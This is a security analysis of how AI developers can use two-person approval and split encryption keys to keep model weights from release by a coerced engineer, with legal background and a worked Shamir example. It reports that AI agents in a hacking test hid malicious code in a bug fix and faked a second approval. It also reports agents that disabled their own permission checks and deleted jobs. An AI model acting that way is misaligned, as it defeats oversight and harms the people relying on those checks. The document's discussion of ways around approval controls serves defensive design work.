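# Multi-party authorization and split key custody against the compulsion of individual engineers

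## How an engineer can be compelled, and what a protective design must achieve

Multi-party authorization and split key custody are ways of controlling access to a secret so that no single person can release it. Under multi-party authorization, a system carries out a sensitive action only after two or more people approve it. Under split key custody, several people each hold one piece of an encryption key, and the key works only when enough of them combine their pieces. For an AI developer, the secret is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Companies mostly adopt these arrangements to guard against theft and mistakes, but they are also relevant to the danger that a government, or anyone else able to detain or threaten people, forces an employee to help it get the weights.

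In a hypothetical case, an engineer whose job includes moving model weights between data centres flies abroad for a conference. At the border, officers take her laptop and phone for a security check, lead her to a side room and, some hours later, tell her that she is going to help them copy her company's newest model. The parts of this case are ordinary. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that states often get into people's devices at airports under the pretext of a security inspection, and capable states can also reach devices left in hotel rooms. The paper also lists extortion among the ways of obtaining an AI developer's secrets. The threatened harm can be physical, legal or financial, and in extreme cases it is directed at the person's family.

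### Disclosure, surrender and action

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, explains that weights deserve more protection than almost anything else a developer owns because they combine the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024, RAND put the size of frontier models at terabytes and expected them to grow. No engineer can memorize that much data, so the officers in the side room need something else from her.

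She is a custodian, meaning a person whose approval, credential or key share counts towards access to the weights. Compulsion means forcing an unwilling person to help, by legal order, detention or threat. It can take three forms:

- Compelled disclosure: she has to say what she knows, such as a password, the location of the weights or the names of the colleagues who approve requests.
- Compelled surrender: she has to hand over what she holds, such as a laptop, a security token or a key share.
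- Compelled action: she has to do what she is able to do, such as log in, approve a request or start a copy.

A defence against one form of compulsion can be useless against another. If an engineer travels with an empty laptop, surrendering it yields nothing, but she can still disclose what she knows. If a hardware device holds the key and never exports it, she cannot disclose the key, though she may still be able to log in and have the device use it. A rule requiring a colleague's approval limits what she can do alone, but not what she can explain.

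### Why an honest engineer is a separate problem

Corporate security tends to look for outsiders who break in and insiders who have turned against their employer, and a compelled engineer is neither. An outsider has to steal or forge credentials, which can leave traces, but she uses her own. If she logs in under orders, the log shows the right person using the right token for a task she performs every month. RAND's recommended measures include automated detection of unusual behaviour, which will catch her if the copy is odd in size, timing or destination. It is much less likely to catch her if the request looks routine.

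Vetting gives limited protection against compulsion. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily protected AI facilities, proposes five tiers of personnel checks, rising from baseline screening to verified interviews with the employee and with references. These checks are good for judging whether someone is likely to sell out the company, but an engineer who passes them all can still give in when an officer implicitly threatens her parents by mentioning their address. Honest, loyal employees are also vulnerable to manufactured leverage, which gives them something to hide from their own security team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an adversary talks someone into a small improper favour, reveals afterwards that it was a serious and possibly illegal breach, and threatens to report it unless the help continues.

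Unlike a bribed insider, who keeps quiet by choice, a compelled one may be under a legal order to keep quiet or may believe that telling the company will get someone at home hurt. So the company cannot rely on a procedure that begins with the employee reporting the coercion.

The company has one advantage in that the engineer is on its side until the pressure starts. She has good reason to want her own access limited, and she will not spend months looking for accomplices or loopholes as a bribed insider might. The company can therefore build the defence with her help and with her full knowledge of how it works, but the defence should not depend on her courage. The safe assumption is that a compelled custodian gives in completely and puts everything she knows, holds and can do at the coercer's disposal.

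### What the law lets a state demand

A state's statutes partly determine how many custodians it can put in that position. Statutes differ in whom an authority may order and what it may ask for.

Section 49 of Britain's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, as it stood in May 2026, is one of the more closely drafted powers. It covers encrypted material that the authorities already have or are likely to get. An official with the right permission may serve a notice on anyone they reasonably believe has the key. The notice must be proportionate and rest on a ground such as national security or the prevention of crime, and there must be no other reasonably practicable way to read the material. Officers who had lawfully seized the engineer's laptop could use this power to demand the key to its disk, but they could not use it for weights on a foreign server that they had no prospect of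 obtaining. Section 49 provides for disclosure and does not oblige the engineer to log in to her employer's systems and fetch something.

The section also gives junior staff some protection. Where more than one person in a company has the key, the notice must normally go to a director or other senior officer or, failing that, to the most senior employee whom it is practicable to serve. This rule does not apply in special circumstances where following it would defeat the purpose of the notice. Because the rule requires that more than one person have the key, it would also seem to exclude an engineer who is the sole holder of a key share. Giving each custodian a unique share may therefore remove a protection that a shared password would have left in place. A notice also cannot demand a key that is intended only for generating electronic signatures and that nobody has used for anything else.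 This exception arguably covers a credential used only to sign approvals.

Under section 54 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, a notice may require the recipient to keep it secret, but only if the authorities obtained the material, or will obtain it, in a way that it is reasonable to keep secret from a particular person. Revealing such a notice is a crime, though the recipient may still consult a lawyer about the effect of the law. There is also a defence if the disclosure came entirely from software designed to signal that a key is no longer secure, and the person could not reasonably have been expected to stop it. An automatic alarm of that kind might therefore lawfully alert the company even when the engineer is forbidden to do so.

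China's law is much broader and vaguer. Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help, and Article 16 lets their staff enter restricted places, question people and examine or take files. Together, these articles cover disclosure, surrender and action. According to *Safeguarding Our Future*, a June 2023 bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the law may force Chinese nationals who work for American companies in China to assist.

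Clarke (2026), a specialist in Chinese law, notes in the commentary *No, New York Times* that the statute sets no penalty for simply declining to cooperate. It does punish obstruction, but it is unclear whether a plain refusal counts. Clarke thinks the question hardly matters in practice, because the Chinese state can make explicit or implicit threats with no legal basis and carry them out, and citizens know it. He also insists that a theoretical duty on every citizen is no evidence that any given citizen is cooperating. Designers of access systems should therefore consider whom a state can reach, but should not treat nationality as a sign of disloyalty.

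Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets agencies require technical help from a "designated communications provider", which includes anyone who offers an electronic service to users in the country. The help can include installing software or removing electronic protection that the provider applied. Because the 2018 text defines a provider as a "person", critics feared that an agency could serve a notice on an individual employee and forbid them to tell their employer. The government answered that notices would go to companies. In 2020 Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, an official reviewer, recommended writing that limit into the statute.

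The US All Writs Act of 1789 is shorter and more open-ended. It allows federal courts to issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a telephone company help investigators record the numbers dialled from a line, though the company had done nothing wrong. In 2016 the government tried to make Apple write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone, but dropped the attempt after finding another way in. That left unsettled how far a court can go in making someone build a new tool. The Act names no exempt class of people, but an order under it requires a judge and an existing case.

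Of these four laws, only the British provision is limited to disclosure, and only the Chinese one explicitly applies to every citizen. The officers in the side room may not be relying on any statute. A design meant to protect engineers who travel should therefore not depend on a favourable reading of local law.

### The smallest sufficient group

If a design cannot rely on any custodian who comes under pressure, its protection should be measured by how many people would have to be compelled to release the weights. The weights are usable when someone has them in readable form, or has an encrypted copy and the means to decrypt it. A route is any sequence of steps that ends with usable weights outside the company's control. Each route has a smallest sufficient group, which is the fewest people who could release the weights that way if all of them were compelled. A protective design should make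 this group, on every route, larger than the number of that route's custodians whom any one authority can reach.

Suppose that any *t* of a route's *n* custodians are enough to act, and that a given authority can reach *k* of them. The route holds against that authority if *k* is smaller than *t*. The design holds if this is true for every route and every authority.

Only custodians count towards *k*. A state that can detain five hundred of the company's employees still cannot use a route that needs two custodians if only one of those employees is a custodian for it. Counting custodians can mislead when they are not interchangeable, for instance when a release needs one engineer and one security officer. The exact condition is that no authority can reach every member of any group that could approve the release. Ten engineers in one country cannot meet that release requirement if all the security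 officers live in another.

A made-up developer with three routes shows how the test works.

| Route to usable weights | People needed (*t* of *n*) | Most custodians one authority can reach (*k*) | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary export, by approved request | 3 of 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Restoring the encrypted backup | 2 of 5 | 2 | No |
| Maintenance login on the servers that run the model | 1 of 4 | 1 | No |

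The export procedure is the strictest of the three, but anyone who can compel a single administrator will use the maintenance login instead. Raising the export rule from three approvals to five would therefore not slow the attack. The company should require two administrators for maintenance and three shares for the backup, so that compelling one administrator is not enough on any route. RAND reached the same view of weight security in general. It found that distinct kinds of attack often work as independent paths to the weights, so extra spending on defending against one does not make up for a gap in another. RAND gives the example of a company with otherwise comprehensive security that has left a less secure copy of the weights somewhere.

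The repaired design has thin margins, and they can change. Suppose the four administrators live in four countries. When one of them flies to a conference in a country where another lives, that country's authorities can reach two, and the maintenance route fails the test until she leaves. An administrator whose parents live under a given government also arguably counts towards that government's *k* wherever she is. Nobody outside that government knows the true value of *k*, which is a reason to set thresholds above the bare minimum. It is also hard to list every route, and a company can apply the test only to those it has thought of.

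### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Developers and policymakers usually describe the strength of an AI company's security using RAND's five classes of attacker. The classes run from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity) and are ranked by the size of the operation that each attacker can mount. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable individual hacker with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is a team of about ten professionals with several months and $1 million, and RAND puts a company's own rogue insiders in the same class. OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state agency, with about a hundred specialists, a year, $10 million and state resources such as legal cover. OC5 is the handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states, with about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5,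 match these classes, so a system at SL3 can probably thwart OC3. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, and in 2024 it judged that level out of reach. The task force behind the 2026 draft standard wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added a parallel scale for know-how, so a company can protect its know-how at a different level from its weights.

A compelled engineer does not fit a single attacker class. Her access is that of an OC3 insider, but the people directing her may have the staff, money and legal cover of OC4 or OC5. This affects how to interpret a company's claim to have reached a given security level. RAND's benchmarks introduce multi-party authorization at SL3, where the insider is someone like a disgruntled employee acting on his own initiative. Requiring two approvers protects well against him, because he would have to recruit the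 second, but less well against a state that can detain both at the same time. Whether two is enough depends on where the two people are. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also calls for dual authorization of critical operations on the most sensitive models, and for two-person integrity, meaning that nobody works alone, in the areas that hold them. RAND's benchmarks include protection of the staff themselves, as distinct from the systems they use, only at SL5.

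In its analysis of states, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign government is trying to copy the weights unnoticed. It expects developers to have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. One reason, under the smallest-sufficient-group test, is that most of a company's custodians usually live in its home country, so the home government's *k* is close to *n* on nearly every route. That government can also serve orders on the company itself. A threshold that withstands a border detention abroad may therefore offer almost no protection against the home government unless enough custodians live in other countries.

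## Requiring two people to approve access to the weights

A company can require a colleague's approval before anyone accesses the weights, so that compelling one employee is not enough to obtain them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed such a rule in 2023 and reported in 2025 that it had put one into operation. The rule raises the number of people needed from one to two on the route it covers, provided that the approver is a real check and nobody can bypass the approval.

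### One access request, step by step

Suppose that the engineer from the border case is back at her desk and has to copy a model to a new data centre. Without a two-person rule she would probably have standing access, meaning access that she has at all times without asking anyone. Whoever controlled her and her laptop, at any hour, would then have the weights as well. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed ending this. Nobody would keep persistent access to critical systems, and an employee who needed it would ask a coworker for a limited period of access and give a business reason. In May 2025 Anthropic described the working system in a report on its ASL-3 safeguards. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the company's own scale, which is separate from RAND's.) A request under a system of this kind has six steps:

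1. She signs in with a physical security key, a small device that she has to have with her. A stolen password alone achieves nothing.
2. She states what she needs and why.
3. A colleague looks at the request and approves or refuses it. The approval has to come at the time of the request, so she cannot collect approvals in advance.
4. The system issues a temporary credential, which should allow as little as the task requires.
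5. The credential expires by itself, whether or not she has finished.
6. A log records who asked, who approved and what happened under the credential.

Ending standing access shortens the time in which detaining the engineer gives officers immediate access to the weights. If she needs the weights for ten one-hour sessions in a 30-day month, officers who detain her at a random moment will find a working credential about 1.4% of the time, compared with every time under standing access. But they can make her request a new one. She knows what reason to give, so the request will look normal in the log. Of the six steps, only the colleague's approval depends on someone the officers may not control.

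### From missile crews to a federal control

The best-known precedent for this rule is the US military's handling of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Two authorized people had to be present for work on a weapon, and each had to know the task well enough to detect a wrong or unauthorized step by the other. In the launch centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers had to turn keys at the same moment in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Anthropic's 2023 proposal mentions a civilian version, the vault that opens only for two people with two keys, and review rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance.

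The standard statement of the two-person rule for computer systems is control AC-3(2), "Dual Authorization", in SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organization lists the privileged commands or other actions it considers sensitive, and its systems carry them out only after two authorized people approve. NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty so that no pair of approvers has time to start colluding, and to consider the danger of waiting for two approvals when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response.

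AC-3(2) is weaker than the military nuclear rule it descends from, which required both people to be present throughout and to understand the work. AC-3(2) requires only that both approve. An approver who taps a phone notification without knowing what a weight transfer looks like satisfies the control as written, but would do little to stop a coercer.

### Approval that an administrator can override

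In ordinary software, an approval is an entry in a database. When the engineer tries to open the weights, the storage service lets her in if it finds a valid entry. An administrator can usually create that entry, lower the number of required approvals from two to one, add an account to the list of approvers, or switch the check off. Helpdesk staff who replace lost security keys may be able to do much the same by registering a new key in an approver's name. Anyone who compels one of these people does not need the engineer or her colleague.

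Cryptography can remove much of an administrator's power over the approval process. Each approver signs the exact request with a private key that never leaves their device, and the machine that holds the weights' decryption key uses it only after verifying both signatures. An administrator can still delay or delete requests but cannot forge a signature. Splitting the decryption key among several holders reduces the administrator's power further.

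If one person can change which signatures the guarding machine accepts or which software it runs, that person can add a key of their own. The two-person rule therefore has to cover the approval system's code, settings and list of approvers, as well as the replacement of lost credentials. A waiting period before a new approver or replacement key becomes active gives other people time to object. Cryptographic approval protects only the unlocking of the weights. Once a model is running, its weights are in readable form in the chips' memory, and people who can control those machines may not need to unlock anything.

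The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) accepts either kind of enforcement for dual authorization. The two kinds work about equally well against a dishonest researcher without administrator rights, but they differ greatly against a state that can detain an administrator. A standard written to address compulsion would probably require cryptographic enforcement for the weights.

### Other ways in which one person may be enough

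The smallest number of people a coercer needs is the minimum of 2, *a*, *e* and *c*. Here *a* is the fewest administrators who could together override the approval system, *e* is the fewest people needed to trigger an emergency override, and *c* is the fewest needed to put new code on machines that hold the weights. If *a*, *e* or *c* is one, the approval rule has not raised that number.

Even the 2 in this formula is too high if the approver approves everything. An engineer who gets thirty legitimate requests a week from colleagues she likes will soon stop reading them. Pairs of colleagues may also get into the habit of approving each other's requests. The most effective remedy is to have fewer requests. RAND notes that most uses of model weights do not require flexible read access to all of them, so developers can let staff work with a model through interfaces that prevent them from copying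 it. Anthropic likewise planned in October 2024 to give researchers tools that don't provide direct access to the weights, according to the update log of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The remaining requests are then rare enough for approvers to read carefully. A company can also test its approvers by occasionally sending them requests they should refuse.

Having the system pick the approver at random is a further safeguard, because a coercer who controls the engineer would otherwise have her pick the most compliant colleague or one who is also under pressure. Suppose six people can approve and the coercer can reach one of them. The chance that the system picks that person is 1/6, or about 17%. But if the engineer can cancel and resubmit freely, ten tries raise the chance to 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. A resubmitted request should therefore go back to the original approver, and a string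 of cancelled requests should raise an alarm.

Companies often let one on-call engineer bypass the normal procedure in an emergency and explain later, because a strict two-person rule would keep a failed service down while the only other approver was asleep. A compelled engineer can exploit this override by declaring an emergency or causing a small one. The remedy is to separate restoring a service from releasing the weights. One person can be allowed to restart a server, return to an earlier version of the software or shut a system down, since none of this gives anyone a copy of the model. Hardly any emergency requires putting a readable copy of the weights in a new place, so that action can still require two approvals at all hours if the company has approvers on call in several time zones. Any use of an override should immediately alert people outside the on-call engineer's own team. Anthropic's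 May 2025 report listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do.

An engineer can also try to get the weights without requesting them. The servers that answer users' questions have to load the weights, so code running on those servers already has access. If she can change that code on her own, she can make it copy the weights. A two-person rule for the weights therefore needs a matching rule for code. Reviewing code is harder than reviewing an export request, because a harmful change can be a few lines in a large and mostly useful update. Anthropic's 2025 measures include extra reviews for some changes, mandatory cryptographic signatures on code, and named teams that own the critical parts.

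Thiergart and colleagues would go much further in their draft, allowing the isolated zones that hold the weights to run only software that staff have tested and signed. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside them. They also warn that an attacker may combine several individually approved operations to get data out, and they call defending against this an unsolved problem for current chips. Limits on how much data can leave a zone provide a backstop when a reviewer misses something.

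### What an approver adds when the request looks normal

If the company has closed all these routes, the coercer can still make the engineer submit an ordinary request, at an ordinary time, for a transfer she really is supposed to make that week. The approver can stop it only if she notices that something is wrong, refuses, and is out of the coercer's reach. Assuming these three are independent, an approver who notices one compelled request in five, refuses nine in ten of those, and is out of reach 95% of the time stops 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 17%, of attempts. These numbers are invented, but they show which improvements would help most. Making the approver refuse every time she notices raises the figure only to 19%, while doubling her chance of noticing raises it to 34%.

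Coerced requests are hard to notice because the approver sees only what the requester wrote. A compelled engineer can give an innocent reason, get the credential, and use it for something else. The company can make this harder by having the approver authorize a specific operation, such as copying a particular model to a particular machine once. The system then carries out only that operation, and a copy to any other destination needs a new request. If the coercer wants the weights sent somewhere the company never sends them, the engineer has to make a visibly unusual request.

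The approver also needs information from sources other than the requester, such as whether the transfer is on the project's schedule and whether the requester is supposed to be travelling. A phone call helps somewhat, since it is harder to sound normal under duress than to type normally. Secret duress phrases are less reliable than they appear, because a custodian who gives in completely will reveal the phrase too, and using it takes courage that designers should not count on.

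A junior approver may not want to hold up a senior colleague over a vague feeling, so the company has to make clear that anyone may refuse without giving a reason and that refusing has no consequence except delay. A harder problem arises when the approver knows that her colleague is being coerced. If she believes that officers will hurt the colleague unless she approves, she is under compulsion too, so being in another country is not enough to put her out of reach. It helps if she has no contact with the coercer, and if the system automatically rejects requests once anyone reports that a custodian is missing or detained.

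### Can an AI agent count as one of the two people?

AI agents now do much of the work that the two-person rule is meant to control. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems by August 2026. In a later securities filing, the company put Claude's share of code contributions for September at over 90%. An agent often works with the credentials of the engineer who started it, so it can file requests, write justifications and propose code in her name.

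An AI agent that requests access for an engineer does not count as a second person, because anyone who can coerce the engineer can make her tell the agent what to request. Agents may also make the approver's job harder, since they can write fluent justifications in any quantity and give a busy approver many more requests to review. Requiring a physical touch on a security key at least involves a person in each request for the weights.

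Treating an agent as an approver is more dangerous. If the engineer can start or instruct the agent that approves her request, one person has supplied both approvals. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a July 2026 incident in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models with their normal safeguards off and internet access allowed. In ten runs, agents took action against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent offered an open-source project a genuine bug fix containing hidden malicious code, then used a second account to make it look as if someone had approved the change. The project's records would have shown two accounts, though one agent controlled both. An approval system should therefore count the independent people behind an action rather than the accounts.

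There is a reasonable case for using an AI agent as an approver if a separate team runs it under fixed instructions. It does not get tired, it reads every line, and no one can coerce it through detention or threats to family. But someone can change its instructions or replace the model it runs on, and compelling that person has the same effect as compelling the agent. Carefully worded text in a request might also mislead it. If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may miss the same problem both times. The safest arrangement lets an agent refuse or raise an alarm but never lets its approval replace a person's. A compromised agent then leaves the company no worse off than it would be without one. The reference to two authorized "individuals" in AC-3(2) already points toward requiring people.

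Anthropic's published practice is partly in line with this. In 2025 it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. Its safety roadmap, as of May 2026, set a goal of keeping central records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and having AI search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Coverage was far from complete in the summer of 2026. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No monitoring covered these agents, and staff learned of them only through the deletion. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass, but automated monitoring still did not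 cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters. The checks were bypassed without anyone intending harm, and a compelled engineer could do the same thing deliberately and pass it off as an accident.

### What developers promise, and whom they leave out

Anthropic's commitments are the most instructive because they define which insiders they exclude. The October 2024 plans called for a hardware security key, a stated reason, approval by a second employee and a time limit on access. The policy then excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats ASL-3 had to protect against. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It began using the ASL-3 safeguards, including two-person approval, the same month.

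Under the footnote, a basic insider has no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. "Sophisticated" therefore describes a person's job, not their skill. An engineer who moves weights between data centres is a sophisticated insider because she can request access, and once a government puts pressure on her she is presumably a state-compromised one too. Anthropic built a two-person system for people who can request the weights but did not promise that its safeguards as a whole would withstand such a person. The system may still help against compulsion, and Anthropic said in its May 2025 announcement that it would continue to improve its defences against more sophisticated insider threats. But ASL-3 is not an assurance that compelling one custodian would be insufficient to obtain the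 weights.

Anthropic has not widened the promise since. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also recommends measures for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following on its own. For AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research, these include security of roughly RAND's SL4 and controls on insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". The controls are mainly meant to stop insiders from misusing powerful models, but limiting the chief executive's access would also reduce what a government could gain by detaining him. According to ai.rud.is, the risk report of August 2026 lists two-party approval among ten security controls and still excludes sophisticated insiders. It adds that no leading developer, including Anthropic, is secure against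 them or against states using previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without indicating which, so outsiders cannot tell whether two-party approval has exceptions.

OpenAI described a similar arrangement in June 2024, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. Access to storage holding model weights required approval from several people and lapsed unless someone renewed it. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions to employees who asked for access, but people made the final decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied on RAND's security levels instead. Its February 2025 version recommended about SL2 for models with dangerous biological or hacking abilities, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Since RAND's benchmarks introduce multi-party authorization at SL3, following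 them would require a two-person rule only for the models that could affect AI research. In these documents, neither company made a specific promise about employees under compulsion.

The draft SL5 standard has the strictest requirements. Every dual authorization for the weights must include at least one custodian, a member of the highest of five personnel tiers. The company must re-screen custodians every 13 months, compared with every 18 for the lowest tier. It must also monitor their use of the most restricted systems intensively and restrict what they may do after they leave. Only custodians may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

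Two-person presence lets someone in the same room see what the engineer is doing, which comes closer to the nuclear rule than remote approval does. But both people are then in the same country, and its government can detain them both. The custodian requirement has a similar weakness if all the custodians live near the same data centre. A company that fears its host government would do better to combine a witness on the spot with an approver abroad. The draft makes this harder because it leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff of international offices to an equivalent standard. It also assumes networks with no outside connections, and Anthropic said in its roadmap that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

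### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

The definition of an insider became contentious because Anthropic runs its models partly on other companies' machines. While the May 2025 version of the policy was in force, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was breaking its commitment to strong protection against corporate espionage teams. According to the critic, executives and data-centre staff at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could get physical access to machines holding the weights, and a rival with that access might be able to take the weights. The critic said most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees, so the policy's exclusion of insiders did not cover staff at these companies. If it did, it covered perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers would have expected 50 to 100.

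An Anthropic employee replied that "insider" normally includes people at partner companies who have authorized access to the weights, and that there were not thousands of them. The commitment still applied to partner staff who could touch the machines but lacked that authorization, and the employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them. The employee also could not explain the policy's wording and offered to push for clarification. Another reply cited Amazon's Nitro servers, which are designed so that Amazon's own operators cannot read customers' data, and an outside review that found no gap in that design. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

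The critic has the stronger argument about the wording, because the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which is broader than authorized access to the weights themselves. The exchange did not settle whether the protection is adequate, which is a separate question about hardware. Anthropic does require outside hosts of its models to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, approval of access and protection against insiders.

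The dispute matters less for compulsion, because both readings of the policy exclude insiders whom a state has compromised. A government can order or threaten a technician at a data centre on its territory as easily as it can an AI engineer. If the hardware cannot stop that technician from reading the weights, he has a route to them that Anthropic's approval form does not govern, and the company should count him as a custodian.

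### Tests of a compelled employee

No one appears to have published a test of how a two-person rule performs when one of the two is under compulsion. Anthropic's May 2025 report lists coercing employees among the physical attacks it considered and says the company simulated attacks to look for weaknesses, but it gives no result for a coerced employee. The October 2024 plans mention simulated insider threats in general. In early 2026, a staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. That exercise did not test how a human approver would respond to a colleague under pressure.

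Such a test would not be hard to arrange. With the agreement of a few senior people, a company could ask a real custodian to play the compelled engineer for a month. She would use her own credentials and her knowledge of her colleagues' habits to try to move a harmless decoy file that the approvers believe contains real weights. The company could then record how many approvers agreed, how many asked a question first, and how long it took for anyone to raise an alarm. In a second round, an approver could play the compelled person. Publishing even rough proportions would replace the invented numbers above with real ones.

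## Splitting the key that unlocks the weights

An approval rule usually leaves a complete copy of the decryption key on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can take the key. If the company instead splits the key among several custodians and destroys the original, a coercer can't get the complete key until enough custodians contribute their shares. No administrator can lower the number of shares required by changing a setting, because the math used to split the key determines that number.

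### Two layers of keys

Splitting the key that unlocks the weights is more practical than splitting the weights themselves. If a company cut the weight file into five pieces, each piece would give a coercer a fifth of the model, and losing one would ruin the copy. Standard secret sharing avoids both problems, but each share is as large as the secret, so every custodian would have to store terabytes. A typical key is only 32 bytes long. *Mind the Gap* (Kacsmar, Komlo et al., 2020) describes the same choice in Sunder, a secret-sharing tool for journalists, whose users must encrypt any secret larger than one megabyte and split the key instead.

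A company would normally encrypt weights with two layers of keys, a method called envelope encryption. A random data key encrypts one copy of the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The company can store the encrypted data key next to the encrypted weights, because the encrypted data key is useless without the master key. The company splits only the master key. To restore a backup, the custodians use their shares to decrypt the data key, which a machine then uses to decrypt the weights.

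The master key works best as a public and private pair. The public key can only encrypt, so the company can leave it on every machine that makes backups. The private key, which decrypts, is split among the custodians. If a single key did both, the company would have to call the custodians together for every new backup or keep a complete copy of the key at hand.

Using two layers of keys also makes the master key easier to change, since the company has to re-encrypt only the small data keys and not the weights. But if one master key covers everything, someone who compels enough custodians once can unlock every model in storage. Giving each model its own master key, ideally with different custodians, limits the damage.

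### Shamir's scheme

The usual way to split the master key comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Shamir began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their papers so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's method gives each person a single number.

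Suppose that a company wants any three custodians to be able to recover a key, and that the key is the number 11. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The dealer, meaning the person or machine that creates the shares, picks two random numbers, here 7 and 3, and forms

f(x) = 11 + 7x + 3x²

The key is f(0), which nobody receives. Custodian 1 receives f(1), which is 21 and leaves a remainder of 4. Custodian 2 receives f(2), which is 37 and leaves 3. Custodian 3 receives f(3), which is 59 and leaves 8. The dealer can add a fourth and fifth custodian in the same way.

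Three points determine a curve of this type, just as two points determine a straight line, so any three custodians can recover f(0). They multiply each share by a multiplier that depends only on who is taking part, then add the results. Custodian *i*'s multiplier is the product of *j*/(*j* − *i*) over the other participants *j*. For custodians 1, 2 and 3, the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, so f(0) = 3·4 − 3·3 + 1·8 = 11.

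Suppose that a coercer has compelled custodians 1 and 2 and therefore knows the shares 4 and 3. By the same formula, the key is 3·4 − 3·3 + *y*, or 3 + *y*, where *y* is custodian 3's share. If *y* is 0 the key is 3, if *y* is 8 the key is 11, and each of the 17 possible values of *y* gives a different key. Because the dealer chose the 7 and the 3 at random, all 17 keys are equally likely. The coercer has therefore learned nothing about the key, though compelling one more custodian would reveal it. For a real 256-bit key, the modulus is a prime with 78 digits, and no amount of computing power narrows the choice.

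### Creating, delivering and refreshing the shares

The arithmetic protects the key only while it is split, and the dealer starts with the whole key. The dealer also knows the random numbers and every share. Kacsmar and colleagues point out that the dealer has to delete all of this and that the deletion is difficult to verify. Even if the key itself is deleted, someone who finds the 7, the 3 and custodian 1's share can recover it by calculating 4 − 7 − 3, which is 11 modulo 17. If one engineer created the shares on her laptop, she may be able to reconstruct the key alone for as long as anyone can recover the deleted files.

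A company can reduce this risk by creating the key in front of witnesses, on a machine that has never been online, and then destroying the machine's storage. It can also avoid having a dealer by using distributed key generation, in which every custodian picks a random secret number and deals shares of it to all the others. Each custodian then adds up the shares she has received to get her share of the key, which is the total of all the secret numbers. Nobody can be forced to disclose the key, because no one ever knows it.

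A dealer who splits the key must still get the shares to the custodians. Kacsmar and colleagues compare several channels and find that only delivery in person keeps a share confidential without relying on encryption that someone might one day break. The messaging app Signal is adequate if both sides verify each other's identity, but ordinary text messages are not. PGP-encrypted email is a poor choice against compulsion, because a state that recorded the message can read it years later by forcing the recipient to surrender her private key.

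A coercer can collect three custodians' shares one at a time, taking one at a border in March, another in June and a third in October. Share refresh defeats this by changing all the shares without changing the key. Someone creates a second random curve that equals zero at x = 0, such as h(x) = 5x + 2x², and sends each custodian its value at her x. Each custodian adds that value to her share and deletes the old share.

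| Custodian | Old share | Update | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 7 |

The new shares still give the key, since 3·11 − 3·4 + 7 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17. If the coercer combines the old shares of custodians 1 and 2 with the new share of custodian 3, he gets 3·4 − 3·3 + 7 = 10 instead of 11. With a monthly refresh, he would have to reach three custodians in the same month.

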